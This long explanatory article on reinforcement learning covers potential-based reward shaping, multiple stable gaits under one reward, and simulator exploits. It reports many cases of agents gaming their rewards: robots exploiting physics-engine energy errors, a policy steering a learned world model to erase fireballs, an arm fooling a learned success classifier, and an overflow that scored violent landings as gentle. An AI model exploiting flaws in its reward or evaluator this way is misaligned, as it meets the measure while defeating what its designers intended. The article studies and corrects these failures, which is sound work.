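If the episode never ends and the potential stays bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. The addition therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect how the policies rank.

A bicycle that starts 1,000 metres from the goal collects 1,000 points in shaping rewards whether it rides there and stays or circles forever. The ordinary reward for arriving then determines which behaviour earns more, as the designer intended.

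The same method works for the soccer robot. Let the potential be 1 when the robot is touching the ball and 0 when it is not. Making contact adds γ points. Breaking contact one step later subtracts 1 point, which is discounted to γ at the time of the first step. The gain and the loss cancel exactly, however fast the robot vibrates. Ng and his co-authors also give methods for constructing potentials from distances and from subgoals. For example, a subgoal potential for the boat could count the different targets the boat has hit so far, so that a second hit on the same target would add nothing.

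Some consequences of the formula look like mistakes. With γ = 0.99, a bicycle standing still 1,000 metres from the goal receives

0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10

points at every step for doing nothing. A designer who noticed this might well remove it. But these points add up to the same 1,000 that every other policy collects, so they give no advantage to standing still. Leaving γ out of the formula gets rid of them and gives the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). That is equivalent to the correct formula plus an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) per step, which in this case is a small charge for being far from the goal. The theorem no longer applies, but the extra charge happens to favour early arrival.

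When episodes end, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer shrinks to zero. It depends on where and when the episode ended, and so on the policy. The theorem still holds if the designer sets the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. Oddly, a bicycle that falls 800 metres from the goal then receives 800 points for its last step. If the designer withholds those points, the shaping reward contains a hidden penalty for falling far from the goal, which may be sensible but changes the task.

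The theorem also has a converse. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, explains that a shaping reward of the form F is the only kind of addition that preserves the best policy whatever the system's dynamics. A designer who knows the robot's dynamics well may be able to use a different formula safely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward, including those that aren't additions, that preserve the best policies.

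### Cases that a potential would not repair

The theorem compares the task with shaping to the same task without it. If the ordinary reward is wrong, the best policy with shaping is still wrong.

Vamplew reported an example on real hardware in 2004. A line-following Lego robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and Vamplew rewarded it for staying on the track. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, it learned to avoid a curve by reversing along the straight section before it. The robot had no action for reversing, so it alternated left and right turns. Presumably each turn also moved it back slightly, and this movement accumulated while the rotations cancelled out.

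This robot met its stated objective rather than exploiting a shaping reward. The objective was only to stay on the track, and a straight section is easier to stay on than a curve. A potential that increased along the track would have helped the robot discover how to get around the curve, but it would not have made going forward the better policy once learning was finished. Vamplew would have had to reward progress as part of the task itself and penalise going backwards.

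Penalties can cause similar trouble. *Can a Drone Learn to Land Itself?*, Data Party THU's repost of a tutorial by Vedant Jumle, describes a simulated drone trained to land on a platform. The drone's policy gives each thruster a probability of firing at each step. Jumle trained it with REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely if a better return than usual followed them. At one stage, the drone learned to avoid the crash penalty by hovering just below the platform, without ever landing.

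A made-up set of rewards shows how this can happen. Suppose a landing earns 100 points, a crash costs 100, and hovering earns nothing. If the drone lands successfully in a fraction p of its attempts, an attempt is worth on average

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

points, ignoring the discount. This is better than hovering only if the drone succeeds more than half the time. A beginner does not, so hovering is the better choice for a beginner. Now suppose the designer also pays half a point per step for being close to the platform. With γ = 0.99, hovering there forever is worth 50 points, and the drone must succeed in three attempts out of four before landing becomes worthwhile. A reward that measures only distance would also explain why the drone could stop below the platform, where it cannot land, since a point just underneath is as close as a point just above.

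Replacing the reward for closeness with a potential-based reward would bring the required success rate back down from 75% to 50%. This change could not lower it further, because the crash penalty is part of the ordinary reward. The drone would still have to make many losing attempts before it became good enough at landing for the attempts to be worthwhile.

The same limit applies to every local optimum, including the walker that stands still. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so a policy that scored better than all its neighbours before shaping still does afterwards. A potential therefore makes no difference to a method that compares policies only by their total return, such as the random search that Mania and colleagues used. It doesn't create a loop that accumulates reward, but it doesn't help the search leave a bad policy either.

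Potentials do help methods that estimate the return of each action as they go, like the one that trained the bicycle. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several such methods, a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential as its first guess of the return. So the potential's usefulness depends on how well it indicates which states are valuable. If there is a wall between the robot and the goal, for instance, the straight-line distance is a poor guide. The best policy still leads around the wall, but the robot starts with estimates that draw it towards the wall and has to unlearn them first.

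This may be why shaping rewards that fail the theorem's condition remain tempting. A large reward for approaching the goal has a strong and immediate effect on an untrained policy, whatever its effect on the optimal policy. Progress rewards are still in use, for instance in the racing drones of Geles and colleagues. Before training, the designer can check such a reward for loops that earn a net reward by adding up the points for a path that ends where it began.

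## Several stable motions under one reward

A robot can learn different motions under the same reward function, even if that function gives no reward for closed loops. Similarly, a rimless wheel on a slope either stands still or rolls, depending on its starting speed. If two steady behaviours each score better than all similar policies, random events early in training may determine which one the robot learns.

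The simplest case comes from symmetry. Suppose a humanoid with matching left and right sides learns to walk with a limp in its left leg. If the task is also left-right symmetric, the mirror image of this policy limps on the right and has exactly the same return, so the reward favours neither. In most other cases the returns differ slightly, but each behaviour is a local optimum, so the search seldom moves from one to the other.

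### What chance decides and what the reward decides

The best direct evidence comes from repeating the same training many times. Mania and colleagues trained simulated walkers with 100 random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random number generator. Every run began with the same policy, with all weights at zero, so the runs differed only in the random changes the program tried and in random details of the simulation. Some humanoids learned to hop on one leg, some to walk backwards and some to move in a swirling motion. These gaits appeared in the runs that trained more slowly, so they may well have been worse than the ordinary gaits.

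*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) reports the same spread with a different training method and a reward mainly for forward speed. The humanoid's gaits varied significantly between seeds, much more than those of the two simpler bodies. The paper attributes this largely to the humanoid's many joints, which give it many ways to satisfy the same reward or get stuck.

Chance has less influence where the reward depends strongly on the motion. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) reports five training runs of a simulated sprinter with muscles. All five resulting runners covered between 98 and 101 metres in ten seconds. Their legs moved in the same symmetric way, but their arm movements differed, and two had a pronounced arm swing. The paper suggests that the upper body varied more because it contributes less to the reward.

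Designers can also take advantage of a reward that allows several stable motions. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) trains a single policy to walk in 11 gaits under one reward function, which mainly tracks forward speed. A set of coupled oscillators fixes the relative timing of the legs, and the program selects a gait by changing the coupling. With the reward alone, training would have determined the gait. The designers added a reward term for body pitch only when the robot was to walk on two legs.

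### A quadcopter that cannot hover

Wang, Groß and Zhao (2022), in *Aerobatic Tic-Toc Control of Planar Quadcopters via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated aircraft that, unlike the quadcopter at the ceiling, has no equilibrium in the air and so cannot hover. They wanted it to perform the tic-toc, a helicopter stunt in which the aircraft stands almost on its side and swings back and forth.

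Their model is two-dimensional. A stick with a mass of 1 kilogram represents the aircraft, and a single force f acts on one end of it, always at right angles to the stick. The propeller can change the pitch of its blades, so the force can push in either direction. If x and z are the horizontal and vertical position of the stick's centre, θ its angle from the horizontal, m its mass, l half its length and I its moment of inertia, then

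x″ = −(f/m) sin θ

z″ = (f/m) cos θ − g

θ″ = −f l/I

In an equilibrium all three accelerations are zero. The third equation then requires f = 0, but with f = 0 the second gives z″ = −g, and the aircraft falls. It can therefore stay up only by moving constantly.

The designers therefore had no target state to reward. At each time step of 0.02 seconds, the policy received

R = −0.1d² − 0.01(θ + π/2)² − 0.01f² + 0.1t

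where d is the distance from the target point and t the time since the start of the episode. The first term keeps the aircraft near the target. (If it strays 4 metres away, it loses another 100 points and the episode ends.) The second term penalises any departure from the vertical, the third penalises force, and the last is a survival bonus that grows with the length of the flight.

Training ran for 30,000 episodes of at most 10 seconds each, and the group saved every controller whose episode had a return above −50. Some of the saved controllers swing the aircraft back and forth near the vertical, as intended, and others spin it through full circles around a roughly fixed point. In both motions, the force pushes one way while that direction is upwards, then reverses once the aircraft has turned far enough for the opposite direction to be upwards. This holds the aircraft up, and the turning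 effects of the two pushes cancel over a cycle.

| | Swing | Spin |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a steady motion | about 3 s | about 6 s |
| Peak force before the motion is steady | about 50 N | 70 N |
| Peak force afterwards | about 50 N | 25 N |

The spin also takes up more space, and the aircraft needs more than half of the 10-second episode limit to settle.

Wang and colleagues explain that the angle penalty did not prevent the spin because other terms kept the total reward above the threshold. The reward formula gives an average angle penalty of about 0.058 points per step for an aircraft that turns at an even rate. This equals the penalty for being 0.76 metres from the target, the average distance for one of the controllers the group analysed. The survival bonus exceeds the angle penalty after 0.6 seconds of flight. Once the spin was steady, the force penalty may even have favoured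 it, because that penalty grows with the square of the force, so halving the peak force cuts the peak penalty to a quarter.

However, the threshold shows only that both motions scored above −50, and one may have scored clearly higher than the other. The group also collected its controllers during training rather than from many independent runs. The experiment is good evidence that one reward can support two different limit cycles, but it doesn't show how often training would produce each one.

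Controllers of the intended kind differed almost as much among themselves. The group compared three swing controllers with similar reward:

| Controller | Swing angle | Period | Peak force in one direction | Peak force in the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 64° | 0.45 s | 74 N | 46 N |
| Medium | 79° | 0.56 s | 50 N | 55 N |
| Slow | 129° | 0.94 s | 33 N | 48 N |

The equations allow a family of such swings. Averaged over a cycle, the upward part of the force must equal the aircraft's weight. The same force turns the aircraft, so the average squared rate of rotation must be about the same in every swing. Narrower swings therefore reverse more often. The measurements fit this, since the swing angle divided by the period is between 2.4 and 2.5 radians per second for all three controllers.

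These differences would matter on hardware. For later tests, the group moved its controllers to a lighter simulated aircraft by scaling the force with the mass. The fast controller would then need a peak force of about 49 newtons, but the group gives that aircraft's limit as 25 newtons. The designers could not have detected this problem from the return and had to screen the saved controllers with separate measures.

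### Drift under a reward that is flat at its peak

The distance term in this reward hardly changes near its maximum. An aircraft 10 centimetres from the target loses only a thousandth of a point per step. In one test, a swinging aircraft's average position was 0.54 metres to the side of its target and 0.22 metres off in height, which lowers the reward by about 0.034 points per step.

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, explains how a flat peak permits a steady error. The preprint is by one independent researcher, and all its measurements come from simulation with a single training seed. They follow one policy, controlling a humanoid 1.91 metres tall, and Bora extended that policy in four stages on a laptop. The derivations don't depend on that run, but the measurements illustrate them in only one case.

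Many walking robots receive a command for their speed and a reward for matching it. For a command to stand still, a common form of the reward is

exp(−v²/σ²)

where v is the robot's speed and σ sets how sharply the reward falls off. It equals 1 when the robot is motionless. With Bora's value of σ = 0.5 metres per second, it is still 0.99 at 0.05 metres per second, 0.96 at 0.1 and 0.85 at 0.2. A robot that drifts at 0.2 metres per second covers 12 metres in a minute and keeps 85% of the reward for standing still.

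Small losses would not matter if drifting brought no benefit. But drifting affects the rest of the return too, for instance because a humanoid may find it easier to balance while stepping slowly forward than while standing. Let g(v) be the sum of all these other effects. The robot is then maximising

f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v)

The slope of the first term is −(2v/σ²) exp(−v²/σ²), which is zero at v = 0, so the slope of f there is g′(0). If drifting helps at first, g′(0) is positive and f increases as the robot starts to move, so standing still cannot be the maximum.

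The size of the drift follows from the same expression. If the benefit is a points for each metre per second, the two slopes balance at a speed of about

v ≈ aσ²/2

With a = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, this gives about 0.06 metres per second. Each halving of σ cuts the drift to a quarter, but the drift never reaches zero. A smaller σ also gives an untrained policy less guidance, because a robot that is off by 1 metre per second would receive almost no reward.

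In Bora's experiment, a policy trained with this reward crept forward every time it was told to stand still. The policy still scores well on the tracking reward, and more training will not remove the drift. A penalty proportional to speed removes most of it, because its slope does not shrink to zero as the robot slows.

### Joints that settle on their limits

A flat peak still favours values near the right one, whereas a joint for which the reward has no term isn't directly rewarded for any position. Its position still affects the return indirectly, through balance or effort, and training will adjust the position in response to even a very slight effect.

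Suppose that turning a joint further in one direction always helps a little. The return then rises all the way to the end of the joint's range, and the best position is the mechanical limit. A penalty for leaving the middle position q₀ changes this. If the benefit is b points per radian and the penalty is μ(q − q₀)², the best position is

q = q₀ + b/(2μ)

as long as this lies within the joint's range. With b = 0.05 and μ = 0.1, the joint settles 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees, from the middle. Without the penalty it moves to the limit, however small b is.

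Bora saw this happen at the waist. Bora's robot turns at the waist, but its settings for rough terrain came from a robot that turns by rotating its hips, and they included no waist penalty. The waist joint stayed at its limit of 45 degrees on every step. The logged statistics looked better than those of the corrected policy, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%.

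The two policies had different reward formulas, so their reward totals are not strictly comparable. The fall rates are easier to compare, although with one seed the difference could be partly luck. The twisted waist may also have helped the robot balance on rough ground. It would still be a poor choice for a robot that has to face the way it walks, and on hardware the waist motor might push continuously against its stop.

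If the robot is symmetric and the terrain favours neither side, a mirrored policy with the waist at −45 degrees would have the same return. The reward would then explain why the joint went to a limit, but which limit it went to would be due to chance. Testing this would require more than one run.

### Gliding on the hips and walking upside down

A termination rule can prevent training from encountering a stable motion, as one did with the pendulum that hung downwards. Simulated walking tasks commonly end the episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, that this rule saves computing time and helps training to credit good steps. Without it, a robot that walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor collects penalties that also count against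 the earlier walking.

*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that looks for many different gaits at once. It sorts policies by the share of time each foot touches the ground, and for each combination it keeps the policy that moves the humanoid forward fastest. In one jumping gait, the left foot was on the ground 30% of the time and the right foot 22%.

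Without the height rule, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. It seemed to glide along the ground. Both feet had a contact share near zero, although the group had assumed that zero for both was impossible.

The search was meant to find a gait for every combination of foot contacts, including this one, so the case shows that the motion exists and works in the simulation, but not whether ordinary training for speed would have chosen it.

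Dharna and colleagues compare it with a six-legged robot that walks upside down. For *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues built a map of gaits for that robot, again sorted by how long each foot touches the ground. Five levels for each of six legs give 15,625 combinations, and the search found a gait for about 13,000 of them. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, the team thought the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. The flip did not hurt the score because the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second to judge each gait in its limit cycle.

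Ordinary training has also produced an unintended gait in this robot. In *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks*, Brych and Cully (2020) rewarded a simulated six-legged robot only for the distance it walked in five seconds. Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used gradient-based method, "quite often" produced a robot that tipped over and walked on its back. The policy's only input was a clock signal that repeated every second, so it could not sense which way up the robot was. The shape of the legs also helped, because the lower part of each leg extends above the knee and gives an upturned robot something to walk on.

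Brych and Cully call the upside-down gait a local optimum, and the distances they report support this. The gradient-based method reached a median of 1.5 metres, while a search that keeps a map of different gaits reached 3 metres with the same type of policy. The 1.5-metre median covers all of the gradient-based method's runs, including those that stayed upright, so it doesn't measure the upside-down gait alone.

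### When an odd gait is worth keeping

Walking on the back looked much the same in both studies, but in the map it was a discovery, because it was the best known answer to the team's question of how to walk without using the feet. It was a fault in the later experiment, where the robot only had to travel far and training stopped before reaching better gaits.

A collection of odd gaits can be useful after an accident. Cully and colleagues damaged their physical robot in several ways, including removing a leg and cutting the power to one. Its hand-designed standard gait slowed from 0.24 metres per second to about 0.04. The robot then tried gaits from its map, usually found a good one in about a minute, and walked at median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second. With the middle left leg missing, the good gaits were those that use this leg least, some of which a designer might have rejected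 as limping on an intact robot.

An odd motion can work better than the standard one even when nothing is broken. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes small two-wheeled robots that Watson and Ficici evolved to drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to steer smoothly, correcting slightly left and right. Many of the evolved robots instead spun towards the light in loops, which looked wasteful. Spinning still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook solution could not react in time. The spinning robots also got stuck in corners less often, and their method tolerated differences between individual robots better.

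The researchers found that a very large part of the search space produces spinning, whereas the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and occupies only a tiny part. A random search therefore tends to find the motion that many different policies produce. Such a motion may also tolerate small hardware errors, as spinning did here. But a motion that is easy to find can still be wrong, as it was when the quadcopter learned to rest against the ceiling.

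Whether a motion is a fault thus depends on requirements that the reward often leaves out. Wang and colleagues had flight through a narrow gap in mind, and the spin takes up too much room for that. The spin might be the better motion for a damaged aircraft that only has to stay up, since it needs half the peak force once steady. Similarly, a reward for distance does not require a six-legged robot to stay upright, but the physical robot carried a depth camera to measure its speed, and its designers would probably want that camera the right way up.

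The hip-gliding humanoid is harder to judge. It moves, keeps its hands free and can't fall because it is already on the ground, but it could hardly climb stairs. Its speed also depends on how easily its hips slide, and the simulated floor may be more slippery than a real one. Dharna and colleagues group the case with behaviours that exploit bugs in a physics engine, although they describe only a missing height rule and no actual bug. A test on a physical robot would show whether the gait works outside the simulator.

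## Motions that depend on simulator errors or unmodelled physics

Some learned motions, called simulator exploits, earn their reward only because the simulated physics is wrong. Gliding on the hips is different, because a real humanoid could at least attempt it. The error behind an exploit can be tiny in ordinary use and still be exploited, because training keeps whatever raises the return and so leads to the conditions in which the error is large.

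### How a simulator creates energy

At each time step, a simulator calculates the forces on every body and uses them to update velocities and positions. It calculates nothing between steps, so a body that reaches the floor halfway through a step continues as if the floor were not there.

Many simulators treat the floor as a stiff spring that pushes back harder the deeper a body sinks. A real body slows down as it compresses a spring, and the spring's energy comes from that lost speed. A simulated body that crosses the surface between steps compresses the spring without slowing down. Suppose that a body of 1 kilogram is already 2 centimetres deep when the simulator detects the contact, and that the floor has a stiffness k of 10,000 newtons per metre. At a depth d, the spring holds

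½kd² = ½ × 10,000 × 0.02² = 2 J

This energy came from nowhere, and it is enough to raise the body by 20 centimetres.

In one step of length Δt, a body moving at speed v can sink no deeper than vΔt. As a share of the body's kinetic energy, the free energy is therefore at most

½k(vΔt)² ÷ ½mv² = (ωΔt)², with ω = √(k/m)

Here ω is the rate at which the body would vibrate on the floor's spring, 100 radians per second in this example. The energy added by the simulation error can equal the body's kinetic energy with a time step of 10 milliseconds, but is at most 1% of it with a step of 1 millisecond.

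The method of updating can also create energy, even without a contact. The simplest method, explicit Euler, calculates both new values from the old ones. For a vibration with no damping, it gives

new x = x + vΔt

new v = v − ω²xΔt

The energy of the vibration is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting the new values into this expression produces two terms in xv, which cancel, and leaves

new energy = (1 + (ωΔt)²) × old energy

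With ω = 100 and a step of 1 millisecond, the energy grows by 1% per step, so after one second it is about 21,000 times as large. At ω = 10 the growth is only about 10% per second, which ordinary friction would absorb, so a designer who tests the simulator with slow motions may never notice the error.

The two errors can combine. The table shows the same body hitting the same floor at 2 metres per second, with a time step of 10 milliseconds and no gravity.

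| Calculation | Speed after the bounce | Energy after the bounce |
|---|---|---|
| Exact physics | 2 m/s | 2 J |
| Contact detected 2 cm late, exact physics afterwards | 2.8 m/s | 4 J |
| Explicit Euler | 8 m/s | 32 J |
| Velocity updated first, then position from the new velocity | 2 m/s | 2 J |

The method in the last row differs from explicit Euler only in the order of the updates. It prevents runaway growth in any vibration with ωΔt below 2. MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robot learning, updates positions this way, and most current simulators avoid the growth by this or another method.

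Contact errors are harder to eliminate. With the better method, a body that lands at 4 metres per second with a step of 5 milliseconds gains 4.5% in energy if one step ends exactly at the surface, but loses 1.2% if that step ends 1 centimetre higher. These errors would roughly average out over random landings, but a policy that controls the timing of its footsteps can learn to land when the error benefits it. Simulators are also designed to let bodies overlap slightly, because this makes the calculation faster and more stable.

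Energy that a simulator adds by mistake can sustain a limit cycle. A rimless wheel rolls steadily down a slope because its descent replaces the energy it loses at each impact. Similarly, if a simulated 1-kilogram hopper loses half its energy at each landing and a contact error then adds 2 joules, it settles at 4 joules, or hops of about 41 centimetres, whether it started higher or lower. On a real floor, which adds no energy, its hops would shrink until it stopped.

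### Early cases and the errors behind them

The oldest examples come from evolutionary programs, which repeatedly copy the best-scoring designs with random changes. Developers fixed most of the simulator bugs in these cases long ago, so the cases show what kinds of error a search can exploit rather than what is wrong with simulators today.

In 1994, Sims evolved block-shaped creatures that were supposed to swim. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, his simulator used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. Some creatures learned to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. This fits the formula, in which energy grows at a rate of about ω²Δt per second, so twitching ten times as fast multiplies that rate by a hundred.

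Cheney and his colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells, in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed them out again, and the creatures vibrated quickly across the floor. Doubling the time step can quadruple the energy that the simulator wrongly adds at a contact, so the longer steps rewarded small bodies. The group added damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator set the length of its time step.

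Contacts between parts of the same body can cause similar problems. Some of Sims's creatures, evolved to jump, threw themselves into the air by knocking two of their own corners together. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a walker from 2019 that pushed one leg into the other and used the resulting forces to slide along the ground.

The creature that was supposed to cling to the ceiling also left its room through a physics bug. Higueras scored it in 2015 on its average height during the run, so a creature above the ceiling could score better than one attached to it. The list does not include the cause of the bug, but a long time step could let a creature through the ceiling. The quadcopter in the earlier example reaches the ceiling at 6.3 metres per second, so it moves 6.3 centimetres in a 10-millisecond step. If the simulator checks for overlap only at the end of each step, the drone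 could pass through a ceiling 5 centimetres thick without the simulator detecting contact. It would then keep climbing and collect the full return for staying airborne. Some engines now check the path between steps to prevent this.

In a 1997 experiment, Feldt evolved programs to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable held by two drums, and the program sets the pressure on the drums. Programs scored better if they put less force on the plane and pilot. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, because of an arithmetic error. They applied forces so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the most violent landings were scored as the gentlest. (A 16-bit counter, for example, stores 65,535 correctly but turns 65,536 into 0.)

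An overflow also occurred in a much newer experiment, but it probably had a different role. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner in MuJoCo that earns reward for forward speed. They used a program instead of a human expert to tune the training method's many settings. The returns rose far above those with the expert's settings, until MuJoCo failed with a numerical overflow. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, describe the motion. The half-cheetah had learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel, and it did one cartwheel after another until it was moving too fast for the simulator. In one log, the simulator became unstable after about 40 seconds.

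In Feldt's case the overflow produced the score, but the half-cheetah had already gained its speed when the simulation broke, so its overflow looks like a result of the cartwheels rather than their cause. If the speed kept rising until the failure, the cartwheels were not a limit cycle. A reward for speed does not rule out cartwheels, and better tuning made the training program more likely to find them.

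A simulator can also be wrong because of how its designers model the robot, whatever the time step. Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. Dharna and colleagues report that the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Each player moved by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was touching the ground. A person standing on a box can't move it by pulling on it, because the push of their feet cancels the pull. In the game nothing cancelled the force, so a player holding a box carried it along. The hiders used a contact error instead, pushing ramps into a corner at a certain angle so that they went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

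### The Open Ant

A recent case shows that simulator exploits still affect robots. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical version of the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that researchers have long used to test learning algorithms. The physical robot weighs 1.2 kilograms, has a motor at each hip and knee, and costs about $2,200 in parts. Its reward at each step is the distance it has moved in a set direction, counted as negative if it moves the opposite way. The direction reverses when the robot leaves a circle with a radius of 30 centimetres. The robot can therefore keep earning reward by walking back and forth, as the designers intended, and nobody has to carry it back to the start.

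In early experiments, the group trained policies in a MuJoCo simulation of the robot. Some policies earned high rewards by rapidly switching the motor commands between extremes, which made the feet jitter and the simulated robot slide forward. The physical robot could not reproduce the motion. The group shows the jitter in a video but gives no figures for these runs, so it isn't clear how often the jitter appeared or how much reward it produced.

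To reproduce the fault without a learned policy, the group sent rapid commands to the simulated motors and watched whether the robot slid. They then adjusted two settings that control the softness and damping of MuJoCo's contacts until the sliding stopped, which confirms that the contact model was at fault. They had used the time-stepping method that MuJoCo's documentation recommends, so a modern method does not prevent errors of this kind.

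The simulated motors also reacted too sharply to small errors, so the group gave them a lag of 0.12 seconds, the time a joint takes to close about 63% of the gap to its commanded position. With this lag, a joint whose command switches between two positions every 0.05 seconds covers only about a fifth of the distance between them, so the robot can get much less motion from jittering.

Other corrections came from simple measurements. The group tilted a plate of the floor material until the robot slid, at a slope of about 31 degrees, which gave a friction coefficient of 0.6. They measured joint stiffness by pressing a leg onto a kitchen scale. They also found that the cheaper of two motor types responds one time step late, but had not yet added this delay to the simulation.

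The group trained 2,304 policies in simulation without randomising the physics, then tested ten on the robot, with simulated speeds from 13 to 23 centimetres per second. All ten walked in the right direction, but their ranking changed, and the fastest in simulation came sixth. Each policy had a single ten-minute test, and the robot became tangled in its cables during some of them, so some of the change in ranking may be due to chance.

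The policy that scores best in simulation is likely to do worse on the real robot than its score suggests, even if no policy exploits a bug. Suppose that many policies are equally good and that the simulator misjudges each by a random amount. On average, the best-scoring of ten will be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations of that error, and the best-scoring of a thousand by about 3.2. Although a larger search finds better policies, the simulator also tends to overrate the selected policy by more.

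The group also trained the robot directly on hardware, in five trials of 80 minutes for each learning algorithm. With the simpler algorithm, the robot walked at 2 to 4 centimetres per second within about an hour. Lupu and colleagues point out that this kind of training cannot exploit a simulator.

However, the robot changed while it was learning. It wore holes in its feet, which would not have worn out in simulation, and the group covered them with rubbery 3D-printed socks. Its walking also ground fine dust from the wooden floor, which changed the friction. Because the reward measures only progress, a gait that grinds down the feet receives as much reward as a gentle one until the damage starts to slow the robot.

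Most simulators also leave out motor heating. The group estimates that each knee of a cheaper version of the robot needs 0.54 newton metres of torque when it stands on two bent legs, but its motors are rated for only 0.28. When the group stalled the joints under a heavy load, one knee motor shut down after about 30 minutes, at 72°C. In a simulator that ignores heat, a policy could hold such a posture indefinitely, just as a quadcopter could rest against the ceiling indefinitely if its battery were not simulated.

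### Learned models have no fixed physics

Designers can replace a hand-written simulator with a world model, a neural network trained to predict what happens next, and train the policy on its predictions. A world model can be much faster than the original environment, but it is reliable only for situations similar to those in its training data.

In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a program on a task from the video game Doom, in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. Dharna and colleagues describe the program's three networks. One compressed each picture into a short list of numbers, a second predicted how the list would change, and a very small third one chose the actions. The third network trained entirely on the second one's predictions. In early experiments, it learned to move so that the monsters never fired during some runs. If a fireball began to form, the network moved in a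 way that made the fireball disappear.

In the real game, movement does not extinguish fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a policy relying on this kind of error usually leads into situations far from the training data, where the predictions are wrong. They also gave their controller access to the internal state of the predicting network, which is more like the game's own memory than the screen a human player sees. This access made it easier for the controller to steer the predictions.

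Unlike a contact error, the errors in a world model can't be fixed by correcting one particular bug. If a simulated floor has the wrong stiffness, the error is the same everywhere, and an engineer can correct it by measuring a real floor. A world model's errors vary with the situation, and most occur where nobody has checked. *Specification Gaming Examples* cites a 2017 report of the same problem in control tasks, where planners chose plans that passed through the worst-modelled parts of the environment.

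The half-cheetah was trained with a method of this type, which had two protections against plans that rely on false predictions. First, Zhang and colleagues trained several networks to predict the robot's motion and averaged the predicted returns. A plan that benefits from one network's mistake scores well on average only if the other networks make a similar mistake or the error is very large. Second, the program carried out its plans, recorded what happened and retrained the networks on the results, which would tend to correct any false prediction a plan had relied on.

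The program carried out the plans in MuJoCo, so retraining fitted the networks to MuJoCo's physics, including any errors, and could not protect against those errors. On a physical robot, the same loop would bring the networks closer to real physics, but the robot would have to try out some bad plans.

A learned reward can fail in the same way as a learned model of motion. In a robot experiment that Singh reported in 2019, a network classified images by whether an arm had pushed an object onto a marker. The arm learned a peculiar movement that made the network classify the attempt as a success with complete confidence, although the object was still in the wrong place. The network's training data had not included that kind of failure.

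### Unintended solutions in real physics

Working without a simulator avoids its errors, but physical systems also offer possibilities that a designer has not considered. In the clearest example, Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary program to connect transistors on a physical board into an oscillator, a circuit whose output repeats at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, the components that normally set the rate. Circuits were rewarded for producing any output, for having the right frequency and for being steady.

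Dharna and colleagues describe a circuit that scored almost perfectly but did not oscillate. It worked as a radio receiver, with the board's metal tracks acting as an antenna, and amplified signals from nearby computers. The test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signal looked steady for that long. Over longer periods, its frequency fluctuated rapidly. A longer test might have revealed the problem, but more accurate physics could not have, because the signal was real.

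Thompson's circuit, also evolved on a physical chip, distinguished two tones, as he wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and depended on peculiarities of that chip. It performed worse when he switched off parts not connected to the main circuit. A policy that learns on a single physical robot could similarly come to depend on that robot's quirks and then fail on a supposedly identical one. The spinning light-seekers' method, by contrast, tolerated differences between robots.

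Ecarlat and colleagues used a program to search for many different ways a robot arm could move a small box around a table. They then disabled the arm's gripper so that it could no longer open or close, and expected only clumsy pushing. The search found a motion in which the arm swept quickly across the table and struck the box so that the box forced the fingers apart, and the gripper then held it firmly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* does not state whether the arm was physical or simulated. The trick does not obviously need a simulator error, since the box could still push fingers that the motor can't move, but whether it works would depend on how stiff the disabled gripper is.

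In another case from the same collection, the simulator contained a bug, but the arm's solution was physically plausible. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated arm when training began to take five times as long. A change to the simulator had disabled the main motor that turned the arm. The arm still reached its targets by moving its elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. Presumably only the quick movement was forceful enough to overcome the friction at the base. A real arm might manage this if its disabled motor let the base turn.

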